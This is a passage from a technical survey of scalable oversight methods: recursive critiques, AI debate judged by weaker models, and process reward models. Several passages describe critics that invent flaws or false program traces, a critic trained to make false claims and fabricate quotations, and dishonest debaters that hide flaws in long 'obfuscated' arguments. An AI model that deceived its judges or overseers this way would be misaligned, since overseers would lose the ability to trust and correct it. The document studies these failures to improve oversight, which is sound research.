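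| Subject | One answer | One critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 58% | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 82% | 87% | 91% |
| Chinese | 72% | 79% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 84% | 85% | 86% |

A critique of critiques was more accurate than a vote of five answers in every subject, by 4.5 points on average. This is reasonable evidence that reading other people's reasoning helps more than counting their answers. But the first hypothesis is about the second level of criticism, so the fair comparison is with a vote of three critiques. The average advantage over that vote was only 1.6 points, or one question in 64, which is smaller than the standard error of each accuracy (about 4 to 6 points).

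The participants also never graded a critique. They answered the question, and could do so while ignoring everything the critics had written. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that judging gets easier, because the material they read was also getting better. To see how much this could explain, suppose that a share p of the inputs at one level are right, that errors are independent, and that a judge who sees two equally right or equally wrong inputs follows them. If exactly one input is right, the judge picks it with probability s. Accuracy at the next level is then

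p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)s.

With s fixed at 80%, accuracy rises from 66% to 80%, 89% and then 95%. The participants' accuracy in mathematics was 66%, 83%, 91% and 94%. An overseer who found judging equally hard at every level could therefore produce nearly the same results. In reality, the critics' errors overlapped because they had read the same two answers, so we cannot tell from this calculation how hard the participants found each level.

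The time participants took is more direct evidence. In Chinese, the average time per question fell from 17.8 minutes when answering to 10.3 when criticising critiques. It also fell on the civil service questions, from 16.3 to 12.6, but rose slightly in mathematics, from 14.6 to 15.5. Participants also became more confident in every subject. But seeing several people agree would make anyone faster and more confident, whether or not those people were right.

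### Recursive critiques by models

For scalable oversight, the more relevant experiment had people judge the work of models that were better at the task. Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions and had two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 write the answers and critiques. These are averages over both subjects and both models:

| What participants read | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy of the model outputs they read last |
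|---|---|---|
| The question only | 39% | – |
| Plus two answers | 62% | 57% |
| Plus two critiques | 64% | 59% |
| Plus two critiques of critiques | 64% | 62% |

People who could answer only 39% of the questions on their own still improved on the model's answers by 5 points. But nearly all the benefit came from the first step, an ordinary comparison of two answers. Adding the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in the other. The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got wrong, where an overseer would most need a critic to find something new.

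When models did all the judging, critiques at any level seldom improved on the accuracy of the first answers. Wen and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 70% of its attempts. On such questions from competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 32% to 35% with one level of critique and to 36% with three. When exactly one of its two initial answers was right, it reached the right answer only 52% to 56% of the time, depending on the level. With s this close to 50%, the formula above predicts almost no improvement.

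When both initial answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right one less than 2% of the time at every level. Gemma 2 9B did so 14% of the time at the first level but only 3% by the third, so extra levels made it more likely to go along with a shared mistake. Both models date from 2024, and current models would surely choose better when one of the answers is right. Shared mistakes are harder to fix, because every critic at a higher level reads a record in which everyone agrees.

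### Do people agree about critiques?

Saunders and colleagues found that, for summaries, two labellers agreed about 75% of the time both on which of two critiques was more helpful and on which of two answers was better. If critiques were easier to judge than answers, we would expect labellers to agree about them more often. If there was always a right choice and labellers erred independently, each was right about 85% of the time in both tasks.

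This is only mild evidence against the hypothesis. Two valid critiques may differ only in how much their complaints matter, which is partly a question of taste. An overseer who needs to know whether a complaint is true has a more factual question to answer. But Saunders and colleagues also warn that labellers may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one.

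They ran a more direct test with models as the judges. Each model had to tell an honest summary from one that a labeller had written to mislead. In one method, the model judged whether each summary contained a flaw. In the other, it generated several critiques of each summary and used the score of the most convincing one. Judging critiques became more accurate as the model generated more of them, but levelled off below the accuracy of judging the summaries directly, perhaps because the scoring model rated valid quibbles as highly as serious flaws.

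McAleese and colleagues found that how much contractors agree when judging critiques of code depends on what they already know about the bugs. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the faulty code came straight from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more when a contractor had inserted a bug and the judges could read a description of it, and they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug. The judges could compare each critique with the description, but an overseer of a stronger generator will usually not have one.

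In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two programs for a hard competition problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between them and could not run the code. Giving them a critique of each program did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers needed many ChatGPT attempts to get a passing program but sampled only one critique per program, and the critic tended to miss the bugs. When the critic misses the bug, the overseer still has to solve the original problem and must also read irrelevant comments.

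### Checking the checker

In training DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues tested critiques in a way that Wen and colleagues' experiment did not, by having the meta-verifier grade whether the reported flaws were real. The critic's reward is the product of that grade and its reward for the right score, and the two parts catch different mistakes. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0:

| What the critic does | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's grade | Total |
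|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a real flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no flaw and gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the critic reported nothing false, so the meta-verifier finds no errors in the critique. Only the expert's score shows that the critic missed something. The meta-verifier's job is easier than the critic's because it only has to judge the listed complaints and doesn't have to search the proof for others.

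Shao and colleagues later labelled new proofs without experts. The critic read each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted repeatedly on each reading that reported a flaw. A proof received a low score if the votes upheld enough of those readings, and full marks if they upheld none. Repeated reading compensates for random oversights. If the critic notices a flaw in 30% of its readings, at least one of eight independent readings will catch it 94% of the time. But repeated reading doesn't help if a systematic error makes the critic miss the flaw every time, and the proof will then enter the training data as correct.

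### Debate as two-sided critique

In a *debate*, two models argue in front of a judge, and each can point out the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. If one model invents a flaw, the other can explain why it isn't one, so the judge doesn't have to refute every false critique alone.

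*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, gave a verdict on the solution. Neither side had to defend a view it considered false. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge read the same kind of solution and defence without a critic.

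The main measure was *macro-F1*. It takes the harmonic mean of the judge's precision and recall in accepting correct solutions, does the same for rejecting wrong ones, and averages the two. The table also gives the share of all problems on which the judge accepted a wrong solution, and how often its correct verdicts involved checking anything. The last two columns run from consultancy to debate:

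| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrong solution accepted | Correct verdicts with real checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 16% to 9% | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18% to 8% | 88% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 28% to 18% | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 14% to 14% | 82% to 31% |
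| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 13% to 15% | 67% to 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not produce the same gain, so debate's benefit there did not come merely from giving the judge more to read.

Some of the gain reflects how badly the judge did alone. For the first pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with the larger Qwen model cut it to 3.3, and doing both cut it to 1.9, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because the score without debate rose, while the score with debate barely changed. A critic therefore seems to compensate for a judge's weaknesses, and to help less as the judge improves.

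Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The later speeches are critiques of critiques, and Wen and colleagues likewise found that when people judged models, the first critique helped but the next level added little. But these debaters were not trained to win. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where training had taught the critic to make false claims, a weakened judge did better when the generator could reply.

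#### Right verdicts for no good reason

The last column of the table comes from Claude Opus, which reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program. Nobody checked a sample of these reviews by hand, but the differences are large. The two judges that gained nothing from debate did less checking when there was a critic. For Qwen3-4B, Claude Opus classed 30% to 75% of correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge had rejected a wrong solution without doing anything to justify the rejection.

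Lucky rejections of wrong solutions count as successes in every accuracy figure and produce correct training labels, but they are weak evidence of how the judge will do on other material. A judge that rejects a program because a critic sounded sure will also reject a correct program when the critic sounds equally sure.

One debate shows how little checking was sometimes needed. A program should have printed 1 for input 0 but printed 4. The critic named this input, although it misstated what the program would print. Tracing the program's few lines on that input would have confirmed the failure. But gpt-oss-20B wrote that the program had a special case for 0, although it had none, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

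#### What the critics got wrong

According to the published rates, the critics agreed with 22% to 53% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pairing. They objected to 4% to 16% of the correct programs, but to only 1% to 3% of the correct puzzle solutions.

A false critique can be harder to refute in programming than in a puzzle. In a puzzle, a critic who claims that the proposer has used the wrong rule must offer another rule, and the judge can try it on the examples. In programming, a critic can write out a false account of what the code does. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. To settle the dispute, the judge would have had to trace the program on its own, as it would have without a critic.

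### Flaws that no one can locate

Debate is supposed to expose bad arguments because the opponent can point out the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues described how this can fail, which they called the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the flaw, despite knowing there must be one, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

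Factoring gives a simple example. Quick tests can show that a 260-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number this size is prime when it is really the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The critic knows from the quick test that there is a false claim, but can't tell which one it is without doing much of the work of factoring. If the critic challenges a range at random, the judge will almost certainly find that the debater was right about that range. Even if the critic picked the range that contains the factor, the debater could split it into a million smaller ranges.

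Here the critic could show the judge the quick test. The problem is serious when the critic's knowledge rests on something the judge can't check, such as long experience with similar arguments. The judge then has no good rule to follow. If it accepts any argument in which the critic can't locate a flaw, it will accept obfuscated arguments. If it rejects an argument whenever the critic insists that it has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. It doesn't help that each step looks convincing, because a judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them hold.

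Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two ways of changing the rules of debate. One of them, *doubly-efficient debate* (2023), is for questions that a person could in principle settle by following a fixed procedure with very many steps. An honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more, because it can carry out the procedure and show the judge where the opponent departed from it. The method doesn't cover arguments that follow no such procedure.

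Their *prover-estimator debate* (2025) no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. These probabilities add up to one expected factor, so the claim that the number is prime fails. To defend the claim, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the factor is.

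The guarantee holds only if the honest side has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. It would not cover a true claim whose only known argument has a million steps that must all hold. It is an open question whether most of the claims that people will want models to defend have stable arguments, and a theorem can't settle it.

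*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that the problem does not directly apply to its experiments, because the theory assumes a different debate structure and particular gaps in computing power. The problem is also less likely there because a wrong program fails on some input, and a critic who finds that input can show it to the judge. The results are therefore weak evidence about subjects where a flaw has no such short demonstration. The debaters were also not trained to debate, so they had not been rewarded for arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. Kenton and colleagues' trained critic invented quotations, which a judge can check against the text, but similar training could reward a more capable debater for arguments whose flaws nobody can identify.

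## Training on judgments of each step

After an overseer has marked the steps of many solutions, a developer usually starts by training a *process reward model* on the marks. This model takes a problem and the beginning of a solution and estimates the probability p that the latest step is sound. Training reduces −log p for each step the overseer approved and −log(1 − p) for each step it marked wrong. The trained model can score steps that no overseer has seen.

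To rank whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are independent. The main alternative is to take the lowest score. The choice can change how long solutions rank. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54, while four steps at 0.99 and a doubtful one at 0.60 have a product of 0.58. Multiplying therefore favours the short solution, while taking the minimum favours the long one. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the two rules did about equally well, at 78.2% for multiplying and 77.6% for taking the minimum.

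Step scores can also serve as rewards for training a generator with reinforcement learning. A simpler method is *expert iteration*, in which the generator writes many solutions, trains on the ones the reward model scores highest, and repeats.

### The two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in 2022, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained one reward model on human labels for each step and another to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would match the answer key. At test time, the generator wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose among them.

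| How the generator learned | Reward model that chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers only | Outcome-trained | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from the outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained | 14.1% | 3.5% |
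| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the step-trained model | Step-trained | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the paper's best-known result, the share of correct answers with errors in their reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from an earlier and larger Google model that had seen only a few worked examples, and the 3.4% comes from a system whose reward model learned from final answers, so the result is not a comparison of outcome and process supervision.

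It is fairer to compare the 12.4% in the top row with the 3.5% to 4.4% for generators that imitated human solutions. Uesato and colleagues count such imitation as process supervision, because a written solution demonstrates every step. Human labels on the steps of the model's own solutions added little detectable benefit. Replacing the outcome-trained reward model with the step-trained one cut reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5%. But the first figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, and the second from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one or both annotators had to object.

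Surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model's step scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest this is because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer. Part of the gap is unavoidable, though. In solution A, the outcome label for line 1 is "incorrect" because the final answer is wrong, which can't be predicted from line 1 alone.

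In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, so that they didn't spend time on obvious mistakes. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

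The generator then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from the MATH dataset. The step-trained reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained one and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison alone cannot show that step labels caused the advantage. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the step-trained model had the deliberately misleading ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled one set of solutions in two ways, once by marking steps up to the first mistake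 and once by judging only the whole solution. A third set of labels came from the answer key. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The large model's whole-solution labels worked better than the answer key's, presumably because they caught solutions like C, which reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision gave similar final-answer error rates, while Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision was clearly better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of labelling. In their controlled experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and outperformed it as the number of step labels increased.

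The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues' experts found far fewer flawed steps behind right answers to grade-school problems than to competition problems, so for grade-school problems, checking the final answer is nearly as good as judging the reasoning. The number of candidate solutions also differed, and Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a larger advantage when the reward model had more solutions to choose from.

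Neither experiment settles whether step rewards make a better generator. Lightman and colleagues did not train their generator on the reward model's scores. Uesato and colleagues trained generators with rewards from each of the two reward models, and the table shows almost no difference between the results.

### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so most later datasets use automatic ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, Math-Shepherd. A model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. Each continuation is called a *rollout*, and a program compares its final answer with the answer key. The step's *soft* label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. Its *hard* label is "correct" if at least one rollout does and "wrong"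 if none do.

The method doesn't need a human labeller, but it still needs an answer key. It measures how likely this particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step, which is different from whether the step is correct.

A continuation of solution A from its false fifth line, 5x = 6x − 7, might find x = 7, put it back into the problem, get 7/14, and notice that this is not 2/5. It might then return to line 4, multiply out the bracket correctly, and find 14. If the model repairs the mistake in this way 30% of the time, the soft label for line 5 will average 0.3. With eight rollouts, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, so the false line will usually get a hard label of "correct".

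The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time even from a sound step, all eight rollouts will fail 66% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of "incorrect". Requiring more successes doesn't solve the problem, because a repairable mistake and a sound step in a difficult solution can both have a success rate of 30%, and then no threshold can separate them. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight upwards and found that the lowest worked best.

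In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels on a sample of PRM800K steps. The hard labels matched the human ones 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the rollouts. The published figures imply that roughly half the steps were wrong, so giving every step the same label would have matched 50% to 60% of the time. Larger models did not give better labels. A more capable model fails less often from correct steps, but it also recovers more often from wrong ones.

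### Rollouts, model judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. They then measured how well it located first errors in Zheng and colleagues' collection and how often it picked a right answer from eight solutions:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Balanced F1 on error location | Right answers, best of 8 |
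|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| A larger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |
| Most common answer, no reward model | – | – | 66.2% |

Human labels were by far the best for locating errors, although there were fewer than a third as many examples. On grade-school problems, however, the model trained on rollout labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels, 74% to 68%. On the hardest problems, it scored only 20%, compared with 44% for the model trained on human labels, and it accepted 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 86%. We would expect this if rollouts on hard problems often fail even when they start from correct steps.

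The order reverses in the last column, although the differences are small and no reward model beat taking the most common answer. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so a reward model that correctly rejects such a solution can score lower. A model trained on rollouts predicts whether the final answer will be right, which is closer to what the test measures. In 259 solutions that reached right answers to the hardest problems through flawed reasoning, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 1% of the errors, while the one trained on human labels located 28%.

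A developer who tuned a process reward model only for best-of-N could therefore end up with an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in several published models. In more than 40% of solutions, these models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer.

Rollout scores also need a different rule for ranking solutions, because each step's score already includes everything that might go wrong later. If three steps each leave a 50% chance of success, multiplying their scores gives 12.5%, but the chance of success is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last step's score alone for models trained on rollouts, and from the product or minimum of all the steps' scores for models trained on labels from people or a judge.

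### Cleaning up the labels

A judge and rollouts make different mistakes, so the labels they agree on are more likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first error at the same step or found no error. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger collection filtered in the same way, reached a balanced F1 of 73.5%. In the best-of-8 test, using the model to choose among answers scored 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for taking the most common answer.

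To catch repaired mistakes, Xie and colleagues have a judge read each successful rollout and check whether it explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the success no longer counts in that step's favour. In solution A, a rollout that went back and fixed line 5 would become evidence against that line. The check raised the accuracy of the labels, but only to between 67% and 71%.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed sharply from the model's own score, and trained again. Balanced F1 rose from 30% with the original labels to 44% after the judge's corrections and 57% after the repeated training, about the same as Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. Relabelling works only if the model is usually right when it disagrees with a label, and the model would learn a consistent error in the labels rather than correct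 it. When the final model chose the best of eight answers, its choice was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the most common answer.

For competition problems with short answers, even good step scores add little to choosing the most common answer. Answers can't be counted this way when the task is to write a proof, so the value of step scores depends more on how well they locate errors.

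### Does training need step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the outcome. In their model, a solution has H steps, each with a true reward. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

A learner can still estimate the step rewards from totals. It considers a set of possible reward functions R and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. The main theorem bounds how wrong this estimate can be about the average reward of a new generator. With n solutions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

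H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

The important quantity is the *coverage* C. It is the largest factor by which the new generator is more likely than the old one, which produced the data, to reach a situation and take a particular step there.

The theorem depends on how much more often the new generator takes each step than the old one did. Earlier analyses seemed to require the same comparison for whole solutions, where the ratio can be exponentially larger. For example, suppose a solution has ten steps with two options at each, and the situation depends only on the number of steps taken. If the old generator picks at random and the new one always picks the first option, the new one takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one did, but it produces its complete solution 1,024 times as often.

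A learner that sees only totals could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, so it is not obvious that this should work. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same situation. What happens next depends only on that situation, so if the errors before it differed from one solution to another, later errors could not consistently cancel them, and the totals would fit badly. Learners that see every step's reward also need data in proportion to C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H.

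Those factors can still be large. Since the error bound grows with H^(3/2), keeping it fixed takes H³ times as much data, or a thousand times as much for ten steps. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the data needed in practice may be far less.

A rollout score estimates the chance of success after a step. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues prove that a developer can safely use the *change* in this chance as the step's reward, whichever model writes the rollouts, but that using the chance itself can produce a worse generator.

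Suppose two solutions each start with a 50% chance of success. In one, the chance after each of four steps is 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so it fails. In the other, it is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so it succeeds. Adding up the chances gives the failed solution a higher total than the successful one, 2.7 against 2.5. Adding up the changes from step to step gives −0.5 for the failed solution and +0.5 for the successful one, because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final chance minus the starting chance.

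### What the theorem leaves out

Language models don't fit the favourable case well. For a model that writes text, the situation is normally everything written so far, so two solutions that began differently never reach the same one. In the ten-step example, the coverage would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each word or word fragment as a step. Process supervision has the same poor coverage, so the theorem no longer guarantees that either method can work with little data, and it gives no reason to prefer step labels.

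The theorem also assumes that the outcome is exactly the sum of the true step rewards. With an answer key, this assumption fails whenever a wrong step leads to a right answer, as in solution C. The guarantee is about a generator's average reward, so a learner could satisfy it without being able to identify which line of a particular solution is wrong.

The model's largest omission is label quality. In the model, verdicts and error locations are always correct, but a weak overseer can be much more reliable at one than at the other. For example, the judges that Pandit and colleagues tested often rejected a flawed proof but flagged the wrong step.

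A judge with balanced accuracy b shrinks a measured difference to 2b − 1 times its true size. If label errors are random, estimating the difference between sound and wrong steps as well as with error-free labels therefore takes roughly 1/(2b − 1)² times as many labels. This is 1.2 times as many at 95% balanced accuracy and 11 times as many at 65%, which is in the range of uncorrected rollout labels. Extra labels don't help with an error the overseer makes every time.

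Outcome labels can be better or worse than step labels. With a reliable answer key, the developer may be choosing between nearly perfect outcome labels and poor step labels. But where solutions with right answers often contain a flawed step, as on Zheng and colleagues' hardest problems, the key is a poor guide to the reasoning, and careful step labels could be much better.

### Step scores learned from verdicts

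Jia and colleagues argue that any practical gap between supervising steps and supervising whole solutions probably comes from the training algorithms. If so, better algorithms should extract step scores from whole-solution labels. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, and marks the first error where the predicted probability drops sharply. This needs no rollouts.

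Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the rule that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. For each step t, their model estimates the probability p_t that the solution up to that step contains an error. It combines these into one probability for the whole solution and learns only from whether the final answer was right. When they combined the probabilities in the obvious way, by taking the highest, the model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to everything before it.

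The researchers therefore use a weighted average, with weights proportional to e^(p_t/α). Steps with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every step gets some, and α controls how evenly the weight is spread. The model can learn which line is wrong because false lines like the fifth in solution A appear mostly in incorrect solutions. Sound lines like the first four also appear in correct solutions, where training lowers their error probabilities.

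On the same set of solutions, this method reached a balanced F1 of 40.2%, compared with 27.8% for Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The researchers chose α using one of the four parts of the test, which may have raised the score slightly. The score is still well below the 56.5% that Zhang and colleagues got with human step labels.

A further experiment suggests that unreliable verdicts explain much of that shortfall. Jia, Fang and colleagues took human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and reduced each solution's step labels to a single verdict on whether any step was wrong. With a well-chosen α, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these verdicts located errors almost as well as one trained on every step label. This supports the theory, because the verdicts concerned the reasoning and not just the answer. Such verdicts save little labelling work, however, because a person who judges the reasoning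 usually has to find the mistake anyway.

### Checking steps while the solution is being written

Step verdicts can also be used to replace wrong steps while a solution is being written, which a verdict on the whole solution can't do. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of writing a sound next step whenever the steps so far are sound. It will complete a sound ten-step solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. If a perfect verifier checks each step as it appears, and the generator retries each wrong step until it is sound, the solution takes an average of two attempts per step, or twenty step attempts in all.

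Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study what happens when the verifier is learned and so makes mistakes. They distinguish accepting a wrong step, a *soundness* error, from rejecting a correct one, a *completeness* error. A single false alarm is enough to make an overseer reject a finished solution, but when the verifier checks each step during generation, a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt. Accepting a wrong step is worse, because the generator builds on it. If the verifier in the example accepts every sound step and one wrong step in ten, the finished solution will be sound only 39% of the time.

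By the main theorem, the combined system either gives a solution or answers "I don't know". Its chance of giving a wrong solution depends only on the verifier's soundness errors, while completeness errors make it answer "I don't know" more often. The system can also use several generators, provided that at each point at least one of them has a reasonable chance of writing a good next step.

A learner that must never accept a wrong step (a soundness error) can make many more mistakes overall. Suppose the right verifier is one of a million candidates, and the learner is told the correct answer after each mistake. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, it makes at most about 20 mistakes, since each one eliminates at least half of them. If it must avoid soundness errors, it has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would reject it, and in the worst case it makes 999,999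 mistakes. Allowing just one soundness error reduces the worst case to about 1,400.

The verifier also has to learn from the solutions that its own decisions produce. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a generator behaves well until the verifier rejects a sound step, and then starts proposing a particular bad one. A perfect verifier never rejects a sound step, so records of the generator working with one never include the bad step, and a verifier trained only on those records can't learn to catch it.

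The theory assumes that someone can supply correct step labels during training and that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect. Neither is guaranteed when a weak overseer supplies the labels. The theory shows how much a good step verifier could achieve and which of its mistakes would do the most harm.

### Step rewards next to answer checking

In one experiment on problems with an answer key, rewarding a model's steps improved it more than checking its answers did. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on grade-school problems. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The model solved 63.7% of test problems after training on this reward, 53.8% after training on answer checks, and 33.1% before training.

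Mixing in answer checks didn't improve on step rewards alone:

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

This is a large advantage for step rewards, but it relied on reference solutions that already contained the right steps, so no overseer had to judge anything. It is also weak evidence that the reasoning improved. The paper's abstract reports more valid steps with step rewards, but in its table of results, 22% of the reasoning was valid after training on steps alone, compared with 40% after training on answers and 60% with 90% of the weight on steps. These percentages come from only 45 questions. The model trained on steps alone also wrote much longer solutions, perhaps because it had learned to get credit for many small calculations.

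In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested assigning credit to steps using a judge that sees no reference solution. The judge, made by their company, FuturixAI, gives a probability for each possible location of the first error. The researchers use these probabilities to calculate a solution's *progress*, the expected share of its steps that come before the first error. If the judge is certain that the first mistake in solution A is on line 5 of 6, the solution's progress is 4/6.

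Step credit should help most on problems that the generator nearly always fails. The training method compares eight attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above average. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero against the answer key, so none is above average and the generator learns nothing. With step credit, a right answer still scores 1, but a wrong one gets half its progress, so solution A would get 0.33.

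The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,758 problems for which it had succeeded in at most three of eight attempts:

| Reward | 500 test problems | Hardest level only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key plus step credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |
| Judge alone, including step credit | 74.1% | 48.9% |

The judge was finding real errors. When the model restarted 800 failed solutions just before the step the judge had flagged, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step. Randomly chosen steps showed no such drop. Even so, adding step credit to the answer key gained only 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to +2.1).

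When the judge had no answer key, it did somewhat worse than the key itself, although the difference could be due to chance. On a broader set of training problems, its verdicts on final answers alone had worked as well as the key (76.8% versus 76.9%). On the hard problems, the judge became overconfident, giving solutions an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were.

The experiment had only one training run for each reward, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Between 42% and 51% of the groups of eight attempts contained no right answer, so step credit was the generator's only signal in those groups. Either the generator learned little from that signal, or 50 rounds of training were too few for the benefit to show.

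## What training does with an overseer's mistakes

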